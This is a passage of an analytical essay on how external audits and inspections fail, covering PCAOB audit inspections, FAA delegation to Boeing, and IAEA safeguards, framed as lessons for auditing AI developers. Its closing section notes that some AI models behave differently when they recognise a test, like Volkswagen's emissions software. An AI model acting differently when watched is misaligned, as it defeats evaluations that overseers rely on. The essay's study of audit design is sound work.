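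An appeals court later narrowed the federal wire fraud law. A judge then threw out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty over the leak, and prosecutors dropped the charges against two others. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) explains that regulatory information did not count as "property" under the law, so the reversals did not depend on whether the leak had happened.

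KPMG could have raised its score honestly by improving all its audits, but improving only those on the list took much less work. The 2016 results were therefore poor evidence of the quality of the audits that the PCAOB had not chosen. Gujarat's factories had a similar opportunity whenever an auditor gave notice of a visit. Locking the papers protected the evidence in 2015, so locking them earlier in 2016 would have limited the damage even if the PCAOB's security had been no better.

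### Why the deficiency rate is not a failure rate

Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the latest results, from parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

| Inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Big Four firms in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
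| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

The rate for all firms had been 46% in 2023, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB reports separately, did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

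The PCAOB looks for audits that are likely to have problems, so its 23% deficiency rate doesn't apply to all company audits. Suppose a firm does 100 risky audits, of which 30% are deficient, and 900 ordinary ones, of which 5% are. Overall, 7.5% of its audits are deficient. If inspectors choose 50 risky audits and 10 ordinary ones, they should expect to find deficiencies in about 26% of them. If they choose 20 risky and 40 ordinary audits the next year, the expected rate falls to about 13%, even though the firm has not improved.

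The published rate therefore probably overstates how common deficiencies are. But inspectors read only parts of each file, so they may miss some deficiencies in the audits they examine. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also correctly cautions against treating the findings as a comprehensive assessment of a firm, although that caution is convenient for the industry, whose own association published it.

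### The sudden fall at the Big Four

George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that the Big Four's audits improved as much as their inspection results did. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he notes that EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been 14% to 17% in 2025 instead of 8%. Kramer puts the odds that chance alone explains the improvement at 1 in 14,000, but this calculation doesn't show whether audits got better, the audits selected for inspection were easier, or inspectors became more lenient.

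Kramer suspects that the Board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Firms can confidentially challenge a draft report before publication. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, while this year's dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July. Kramer admits that this theory requires piling one speculation on another.

Some evidence points the other way. EY says it spent $1 billion on technology and staff to improve its audits. Preliminary inspection results showed an improvement at the large firms in 2025, before the new chairman took office, according to Thomson Reuters. The rate also fell sharply at US firms outside the global networks, which presumably have much less political influence than the Big Four. A general loosening of standards could explain both falls, but it would not easily explain why foreign firms in the global networks did slightly worse.

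The Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, so a low figure is not unprecedented. Real improvement probably explains part of the fall, but outsiders cannot tell how much. The PCAOB could settle much of the argument by publishing how many draft findings it dropped each year and separate rates for the audits it chose at random.

### Whether inspections improve audits

Some of the best evidence on whether the PCAOB improves audits comes from countries that kept its inspectors out. Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's until 2022, refused to let it inspect those auditors. Researchers can therefore compare auditors who faced the threat of inspection with auditors who did similar work without it.

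Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might go out of business. They also more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, found benefits even for clients not listed in the United States. The PCAOB does not inspect those audits, so the firms seem to have improved their work more generally.

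These studies are stronger evidence than a falling deficiency rate because they do not rely on the PCAOB's own judgement of the audits. They are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because the countries that admitted the inspectors were not chosen at random, and may have had better courts or stricter regulators of their own. The measures are also indirect, since an auditor can give too many warnings as well as too few. It still seems likely that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more careful, though it is unclear by how much.

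### The Board in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB has come under heavy political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced four of the five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the chairman's pay by 52% (SEC, 2026).

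The Board has punished fewer auditors since its previous chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research found that the Board completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits that year before Williams left and five in the rest of the year. More than 98% of the year's fines in such cases came under Williams.

Logothetis, who took over in February 2026 after more than four decades in the audit profession, wants inspections to concentrate on firms' quality control systems. Inspectors would still read individual files, but mainly to see how those systems work in practice. A good argument for this is that poor supervision can affect hundreds of audits, and inspectors who read only a few dozen files may not recognise the common cause.

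The plan could also make the PCAOB's work less visible, since the 12-month rule covers quality control but not the findings on individual audits. Logothetis says the Board does not intend to move findings into less visible parts of its reports. The chairman also wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to decide which clients and accounts deserve attention, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Firms know their weaknesses better than outsiders do, but a firm that knows how its assessments affect the selection has a reason to omit problems. Choosing a good share of the audits at random would limit the effect of such omissions.

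A new standard for firms' quality control, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026 in a weaker form than the Board first adopted. In September the PCAOB (2026) dropped a requirement for outside oversight of the quality control system. A firm that finds a deficiency in one audit will now have to look for similar ones in other audits only if the deficiency is serious enough to undermine an audit's conclusion. The Board says the changes will cut costs without compromising its mission to protect investors. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the SEC approved them on 2 November.

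## Boeing aircraft inspected by Boeing employees

An accounting firm and its client are at least separate companies, but many of the people who confirm that a new Boeing aircraft meets federal safety rules are Boeing employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated part of its authority to them. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 in flight. The inspectors' employment by Boeing explains part of what went wrong in the crashes, but very little of the panel failure.

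### Why the FAA delegates

Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who check designs and test results on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer pays them, so their work is a first-party check, which the FAA is supposed to review.

The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One reason is that the FAA would otherwise have to hire a very large number of specialists or make new aircraft wait for years. About 1,400 Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf in 2021, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. In September 2023, the FAA had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers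 overseeing Boeing's production, and only five of the inspectors covered the 737.

Delegates also know the aircraft. An engineer who works on flight controls every day understands them better than a visiting official does, and can spot a fault while the design is still easy to change. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could have the same advantage. In principle, delegating routine checks also frees the FAA's own experts to study designs that are new or especially dangerous.

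The safety record also supports delegation. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification tasks for their own aircraft. Yet from 2010 to 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline, in a system with more than 10 million flights a year. Better training and maintenance may explain much of this record, but delegates clearly did not routinely approve dangerous aircraft.

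### How the 737 MAX's flight software passed certification

Boeing designed the MAX as an update of an older 737 because it did not think it had time to develop a new aircraft to compete with Airbus. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, false readings from this sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

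In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

In June 2013 Boeing employees noted that stressing that MCAS was new might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after computer lessons, without time in a simulator. The employees therefore planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. A Boeing delegate, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed to the plan.

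The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification tasks to Boeing over time, from 28 of 87 (32%) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

On 30 March 2016 the MAX's senior managers approved a redesign of MCAS. The new version could act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser further, so an analysis of the original version could no longer show that MCAS was safe. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying that the system operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. Boeing's chief engineer on the MAX later told investigators of approving MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

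Engineers and a delegate at Boeing raised concerns about the single sensor in 2015, and in 2016 about false readings and whether a pilot could counteract repeated activations. Colleagues dismissed some of these concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly. The delegate's expertise had helped to detect the problem, as supporters of delegation would expect, but no rule required the delegate to pass the concerns on to the FAA, so the FAA never heard of them.

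Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its staff had repeatedly named the system to the FAA and described it as new. The committee's Democratic staff accepted in their report that the FAA had received some such information. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation experts set up after the crashes, found that the details had reached separate FAA groups in fragments. The panel thought that FAA engineers who had all the details would probably have demanded a special study of how MCAS used the stabiliser. Such a study would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

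The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. More independent delegates alone would therefore not have solved the problem, because somebody at the FAA still had to understand how Boeing's safety assessments fitted together.

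### Pressure on delegated staff

Boeing and the FAA have surveyed the company's delegates several times. The questions differed, so the percentages do not form a trend.

| Year | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | 39% had experienced "undue pressure" |
| 2019 | Boeing | 44% reported undue pressure and 37% were concerned about retaliation |
| 2021 | FAA | 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence |
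| 2022 | Boeing | 49% thought interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse |

The 2016 result comes from the House committee, and The Spokesman-Review reported the results for 2019 and 2022. The FAA's figure comes from Levin's article *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. The agency surveyed only 32 of the about 1,400 delegates, so even if it had chosen them at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 52%. Boeing's surveys have a different weakness, since employees who fear retaliation may not confide in their employer. The 45% who saw no change in 2022 probably include some who had never felt any pressure.

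In comments the FAA collected in 2021, one delegate said they had to explain to a manager why they could not approve something, and indicated that the company then looked for another delegate who would, CBS News reported. Seeking out a more willing delegate is auditor shopping inside a single company. The head of the FAA's Boeing office wrote that how Boeing appointed and managed its delegates gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). However, some delegates said they resisted the pressure, and the comments in the FAA's letter included no allegations that anyone had broken safety rules, according to BloombergQuint.

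Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $6.6 million for safety violations that included undue pressure on delegates. The company's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, or about $6.6 million every three hours. A fine of this size is unlikely to change how managers treat a delegate who is holding up a delivery.

Replacing every delegate with an FAA employee would not remove the pressure entirely, because government staff can come under pressure too. In February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office refused to let the company remove copper foil that helped protect the 787's wings from lightning, because its experts feared that this would make the fuel more likely to ignite. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. The managers had the right to overrule their experts and may have been correct. But in a survey of the FAA's own aircraft certification staff, 56% thought that there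 was too much outside influence on the agency and that it affected safety.

### The door panel and its missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing through 14,830 feet when a panel came off its left side. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries. Two seats next to the hole were empty because the passengers had missed the flight.

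The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, found that four bolts that should have held the panel in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about three months before the accident (*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, 2025). The panel moved upwards by fractions of an inch over many flights until it came free.

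On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the panel. Contractors for the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, recorded on 6 September that they had replaced the rivets. A Boeing inspector found that the contractors had only painted over them.

On 18 September somebody took out the four bolts and opened the panel so that Spirit could do the repair properly. Nobody made the removal record that Boeing's rules called for, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and required an inspector to check the result. The next evening, when no door specialists were on duty, somebody closed the panel without the bolts.

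On 20 September a Boeing inspector signed off the area after checking that each step of the rivet work had a signature. The inspector did not look at the aircraft, much as American states had accepted nursing homes' repairs based on paperwork. Without a removal record, the inspector had no reason to suspect that anyone had touched the bolts, and the cabin wall already hid them from view.

Boeing had 24 people on its door team, but the one who usually opened these panels was on leave. None of the door workers on duty that morning had ever opened one, and investigators never learned who opened this one. Several production workers told the NTSB about pressure to meet deadlines, but most of them did not consider it undue. Inexperience and a confusing procedure explain the missing record better than deadline pressure does.

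### Sixteen compliance issues with one instruction

Boeing's instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and listed more cases where workers didn't have to record a removal than cases where they did. It had caused trouble for at least a decade.

| Warning signs about the removal instruction | Number | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| Substantial revisions by Boeing | 11 | 2013–2023 |
| Compliance issues that Boeing disclosed to the FAA | 9 | 2018–2023 |
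| Compliance issues that the FAA raised with Boeing | 7 | 2018–2023 |
| Alerts that Boeing sent to its staff | 12 | 2020–2023 |
| Reports from employees | 35 | January 2019–April 2024 |

The 16 compliance issues included wrong seat fittings, incorrectly rigged escape slides and a wing panel that came off in flight. Sorting them by instruction would have shown the same weakness in all 16, which someone sorting them by part would have missed because the faults seemed unrelated.

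When problems arose with the instruction, Boeing revised it, sent out alerts and held training sessions. The FAA accepted each correction, yet workers continued to remove parts without the required records. Accepting a correction meant only that the FAA thought the plan was reasonable. To learn whether the plan had worked, the agency would have had to check whether the same problem came back.

The FAA did not make the connection in its routine audits either. In the year to September 2023, it carried out 76 audits at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing builds the 737. It recorded 68 alleged breaches but did not specifically mention the removal instruction in any of them. Inspectors may have missed such problems or filed them under a broad heading such as manufacturing process control, which accounted for 33 of the 68.

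The FAA's planning system did little to help. It rated the factory high risk because of its size and number of suppliers, but Boeing's main factories would always receive that rating. The inspectors the NTSB interviewed did not know how the system selected areas to inspect, and it was unclear whether past findings affected the selection. The FAA also normally destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made a ten-year pattern hard to see.

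FAA inspectors knew that the instruction had a history of problems, and Boeing had begun a formal review of the risks in June 2023. But this knowledge did not lead to audits aimed at removals, and Boeing's review was still under way when the panel blew out. Sixteen issues in six years would mean little without the numbers for Boeing's other instructions. The 11 revisions are stronger evidence, because they show that Boeing repeatedly tried and failed to fix the instruction.

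Even a well-aimed audit could have missed the bolts. Boeing's files contained 62 cases since 2018 in which staff had opened or removed such a panel, all properly recorded. After the accident, inspections of 169 other 737-9s found every bolt in place. An auditor who sampled the records would have found nothing wrong, because a removal without a record cannot appear in the sample. The NTSB used messages, photographs and timecards to work out when the panel was open. Auditors could use similar evidence to trace the work done on a few aircraft, then compare it with the removal records.

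After the accident, the FAA carried out a special audit of the 737 production line and found breaches in manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control, according to the NTSB. Process control had also been the largest category in the previous year's audits, so the special audit partly confirmed a weakness the FAA had already recorded.

### Reforms and their effect

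Better protection for delegates might have brought the 2015 warning about MCAS to the FAA, but the other failures need different remedies. Such protection would not have given the agency's engineers complete information about the software. It also would not have prevented the door panel failure, because the FAA already had the relevant findings but did not act on them as a group.

Attempts to protect delegates began before the crashes. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 barred the two most senior people in Boeing's delegation programme from advocating for the company. That November, 39% of delegates still reported undue pressure. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years instead of the usual five. It also asked the company to ensure that nobody interfered with delegates, even when their concerns threatened a schedule or budget (Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights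 Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* describes the terms). Boeing's survey that year suggests some improvement, but about half the delegates had not noticed any.

The FAA also hasn't finished improving its own understanding of new designs. The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open. One is for the FAA to update the rule for modified versions of existing aircraft. Under that rule, reviewers focus on the parts that have changed and can overlook how a change affects the rest of the aircraft, as happened with MCAS.

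The FAA responded more forcefully to the door panel blowout. It put more inspectors in Boeing's and Spirit's factories, began hiring more than 15 others, and met weekly with Boeing's managers. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the FAA also limited 737 MAX production at Renton to 38 aircraft a month. A production limit gives Boeing a much stronger reason to improve than a fine of a few million dollars, because Boeing loses sales each month the limit stays in place.

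More inspectors will not see a pattern if they record each fault separately. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that the FAA track recurring faults in specific manufacturing processes, check whether last year's corrections worked before planning the next year's audits, and keep its records for more than five years. The FAA has promised the inspector general related improvements, with target dates as late as March 2028. But it eased some restrictions on Boeing in 2025 and 2026, before those improvements were due to be complete.

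It is hard to tell how well the reforms have worked. Boeing now tracks measures such as hours of rework and jobs left unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory, which should fall if production has improved. But these measures would not show that someone had removed a part without recording it, so independent checks of finished aircraft are also necessary.

The most promising fix for the door panel relies less on inspectors. Boeing and Spirit have designed extra catches that hold the panel even without its bolts, and workers cannot fit the cabin wall until the catches are in place. Any removed bolts will also hang from cords in plain view. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start installing the new design in aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified it.

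## Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and inspections limited to declared sites

An auditor who sampled Boeing's records of opened door panels could not have found the one opening that nobody recorded. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had the same problem on a much larger scale. Before 1991 they visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year and found no declared nuclear material missing. Meanwhile Iraq was trying to build a nuclear weapon, partly in other buildings on the same site.

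### Checking a state's own list

The inspectors worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check that they keep the promise. The agency calls these checks safeguards. Each state sends it a list of its nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, and reports any later changes. Inspectors then visit the sites where the state says it keeps the material and compare what they find with the reports. In a history of the agency, Fischer describes this system as largely an audit of the state's nuclear accounts.

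The treaty required a full list. If the IAEA suspected that something was missing, it could demand a "special inspection" elsewhere in the country, but it had never done so at an undeclared site before the 1991 Gulf War. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, writes that governments expected states that had joined the treaty to keep their word. So in practice, the auditee set the scope of its own audit. At Rana Plaza, a customer chose the scope, which also left out the main hazard.

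A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state accurately declares three stores of uranium but hides a fourth, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

| Store | Declared (kg) | Measured by inspectors (kg) | Actually there (kg) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| D | – | – | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 100 |

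The inspectors have checked every declared kilogram without a mistake, yet they have missed 40% of the uranium. They would have got the same results if store D did not exist, so if they thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a hidden store, they should still think so afterwards. Better scales or more frequent visits would not help, because they would only improve the measurements at A, B and C. Auditors of a frontier AI developer would have the same blind spot if they tested its public models but not those it uses only inside the company.

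Checking declared material is still worthwhile, because it forces a state that wants a bomb to get its material some other way. Doing so was expensive for Iraq, whose secret programme would have cost more than $10 billion in an industrialised country, according to estimates that Fischer cites.

### What the inspectors missed

Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the inspected areas covered little more than a quarter of Tuwaitha. They contained two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. More than 80 other structures were closed to routine inspections, and a high bank of earth hid many of them. The IAEA consistently rated Iraq's compliance as "exemplary", according to testimony in Iran Watch's *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*, and this was true of the places it inspected.

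After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors access to the whole country. In May 1991 they found most of the declared material, including fuel that Iraqi staff had moved to farmland during the bombing. The other buildings at Tuwaitha were wrecked and empty, and somebody had scattered debris from elsewhere to cover the traces of earlier work.

The inspectors made progress after outsiders told them where to look. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the first team had left. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the type that can fuel a bomb. In June guards kept the inspectors out of a military camp for three days, and the equipment was gone when they got in. At a second camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by another exit. Their colleagues chased it and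 photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. In July Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enrichment and had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium.

The declared fuel was also at some risk of diversion. The IAEA assumed that a beginner would need 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for a first bomb. Iraq had more than that in total but less at each reactor, and the agency set the number of visits reactor by reactor. Fischer calculates that counting the total would have meant at least four visits a year instead of two. Iraq did plan to seize this fuel right after an inspection and turn it into a single weapon. Fischer considers the plan implausible, and the next inspection would have revealed the theft, but that could have been six months away. Four visits a year would have cut the delay to three months at most, but would not have revealed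 the hidden magnets.

### Ways to find what a state leaves out

In July 1991 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told its governing board that inspectors could probably uncover secret programmes if they knew where to look, could go there at short notice and had the Security Council's support. The agency began to use new sources of information, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider powers. The new sources and the wider powers help inspectors detect different kinds of concealment.

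Environmental sampling can show that someone has handled nuclear material in a place, even after the equipment has gone. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory searches the dust for microscopic particles. Israel told the IAEA about a warehouse in Tehran that Iran was emptying, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Revealed Emptying of the Iranian Atomic Warehouse at Turquz Abad*. *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019) describes the IAEA's later report of processed uranium particles at a site that Iranian officials identified as this warehouse. But a positive sample can have an innocent explanation, and a factory that makes enrichment equipment but never handles uranium leaves no such particles.

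Laboratory analysis also exposed a false declaration by North Korea, which in 1992 showed the IAEA a small amount of plutonium and said it had come from a single round of production. The agency's tests showed several rounds. Careful checks of declared material can therefore reveal hidden work that left traces in it. Iraq's secret programme used none of the country's declared material, so there was no mismatch to find.

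Satellite images reveal new buildings, earthworks and attempts at camouflage. American images showed two structures of a type often used to store nuclear waste, which North Korea had left off its list and disguised with trees. But satellites cannot see inside buildings, and they can miss activity in the open. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection in Iraq after the war, recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that satellites missed the Iraqis moving used reactor fuel to the farm.

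Intelligence from member states can reveal things with little outward sign, such as documents in an office or purchases through a front company. In September 1991, a tip led inspectors to two buildings in central Baghdad that contained plans for a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for days because it refused to return the papers. But informants can exaggerate or invent, and governments may have their own motives for sharing what they hear. In the months before the 2003 invasion, the IAEA investigated concerns that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. It found no evidence of this in 247 inspections at 147 sites, and later American-led searches supported its conclusion. Intelligence is most useful for deciding where to look, provided that inspectors can go and check.

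Wider declarations make it harder to hide work inside a known site or in its supply chain, but a state can still leave out a whole site. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must say what every building on a nuclear site is for and report some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can test a false description against what they find. Iraq said that its plant at Tarmiya made transformers, but inspectors noticed that its power supply was far larger than such a factory would need.

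Short-notice inspections catch activities that take longer to hide than the notice period. Under the protocol, inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with two or 24 hours' notice (IAEA, 2023). In June 1991, a three-day delay was long enough for equipment to disappear. Baute argues that with the protocol's powers, the agency could have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. That is plausible, but Iraq might have moved more of the work elsewhere, as it did with its large enrichment plant at Tarmiya. The protocol also forbids the IAEA from checking the wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors must choose where to go.

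These tools cannot prove that a declaration is complete, but a clean result is now some evidence that it is. Suppose that together they would detect store D 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a hidden store falls from 10% to about 4%. The IAEA warned in 1998, in a passage reproduced in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, that finding "no indication" of banned activities in Iraq did not mean that there were none.

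### Managed access

Companies and armed forces often have legitimate secrets in the buildings inspectors want to enter. While diplomats were negotiating the protocol, some European governments objected that it would put commercial secrets at risk. The protocol therefore allows managed access, in which the state may hide sensitive details as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. For example, if inspectors want to know whether a factory hall has been used to enrich uranium, the company could cover its control panels and switch off its screens while they walk through, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for samples. The inspectors would learn whether anyone had handled uranium there, but not how the company makes its products.

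For the most sensitive objects, a machine can take the measurement and show inspectors only the answer. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such "information barriers" for nuclear weapons material between 1996 and 2002. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that the three parties declared the project a success but never put it into practice, because the risk of leaking weapon designs to inspectors from states without nuclear weapons seemed too great.

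The IAEA also limits who can read its results. A British minister told Parliament that the agency had published no findings from its first inspection in Iraq and planned a confidential report to its board (Hansard 1991). On 18 July the board declared that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement, the first such finding since safeguards began in 1959, and informed the Security Council and all member states. The agency can keep most of its evidence confidential and still make its verdict known.

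Since governments sit on the IAEA's board, its verdicts may depend on politics. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* argues that breaches by South Korea and Egypt were effectively non-compliance, and that the board's response added to the confusion about what counts as non-compliance. Secrecy can also make it hard to learn from past inspections. According to Kelley, the IAEA kept its detailed records on South Africa in Vienna, lost them in the late 1990s, and shredded some after they turned up in 2008.

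### South Africa's cooperation

South Africa gave the IAEA its first full test of whether a country's declaration was complete. South Africa had secretly built seven nuclear devices and dismantled them by 1991, the year it joined the treaty. In 1993 it disclosed the programme and invited inspectors to any place connected with it. It also offered to consider requests to visit other places. Kelley, the inspection team's weapons engineer, says it granted all of them.

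By agreement, inspectors could not investigate South Africa's foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, or the military systems for delivering the weapons. Kelley considers these limits reasonable and says they did not prevent the team from settling the matter. But the suppliers' records would have been a useful independent check on what the country had bought, as they were in Iraq.

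Even with this cooperation, the work was slow. Inspecting the weapons programme took about 30 person-days in the field, but accounting for the uranium took hundreds. South Africa had destroyed most of the weapons records before the inspectors arrived, and some of its waste was hard to measure. By 1995, the IAEA had finished verifying that the initial declaration was correct, but it did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

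### Iran's withdrawal of access

Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in January 2016 as part of a nuclear deal with other governments. It stopped in February 2021, after almost three years of renewed American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspectors lost the protocol's wider powers but could still visit declared sites.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed some of those sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs by the agency's 25-kilogram rule if enriched further to 90%. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites later that year, but since a new war began in February 2026 they have visited only the Bushehr power plant. As of 19 November, Iran had still not let them into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

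Before 1991 the IAEA could confirm that Iraq's declared material was where it should be, but it can no longer do this in Iran. According to a confidential report described in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, though this is not evidence that it has. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. The attacks prevented the visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

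Iran argues that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) by its state broadcaster, Press TV. A deputy foreign minister suggested that the request to see the damaged sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. The worry is understandable, because the United States takes part in the board meetings that discuss the IAEA's confidential reports. The IAEA has proposed a gradual return, but its head says Iran now wants a wider political agreement first. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

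### Inspections that rest on consent

All these remedies work only if the state agrees to them. Iraq accepted unlimited inspections in 1991 because it had lost a war. Elsewhere the Additional Protocol is voluntary, and by March 2023 it was in force in 141 states. The right to special inspections applies more widely, but Kelley thinks the IAEA has in effect forfeited it by almost never using it. When the agency demanded a special inspection of the two North Korean sites in 1993, the government refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States the next year postponed the inspection for at least five years.

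Fischer argues that a state incriminates itself by refusing a special inspection. That was a fair conclusion about North Korea, because the laboratory tests had already contradicted its declaration. The inference is weaker for Iran, which has reason to fear another attack whether or not it is hiding anything. Inspectors also cannot locate the material from suspicion alone.

There also has to be a penalty for refusing. When North Korea refused, the Security Council invited it to meet its obligations. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council. Russia and China can veto any penalty there, and both support Iran's conditions for the inspectors' return. The brands in the Bangladesh Accord had agreed in advance to stop buying from any factory that refused repairs, so they did not have to negotiate a penalty each time.

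## Volkswagen's emissions software and AI models that recognise a test

Volkswagen let officials test the cars that broke emissions rules, and the cars passed for years because their software ran the pollution controls fully only during a test. Iraq, by contrast, kept its secret nuclear work in buildings that inspectors did not enter. Like Volkswagen's cars, some AI models behave differently when they classify a situation as a test, although nobody designed them to. An auditor can therefore examine the right car or model with good instruments and still learn little about how it behaves outside the test.

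### The laboratory cycle

Regulators want to compare cars fairly, so they test each one the same way. In the United States, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The schedule is public and takes about half an hour. Manufacturers run most of these tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of them.

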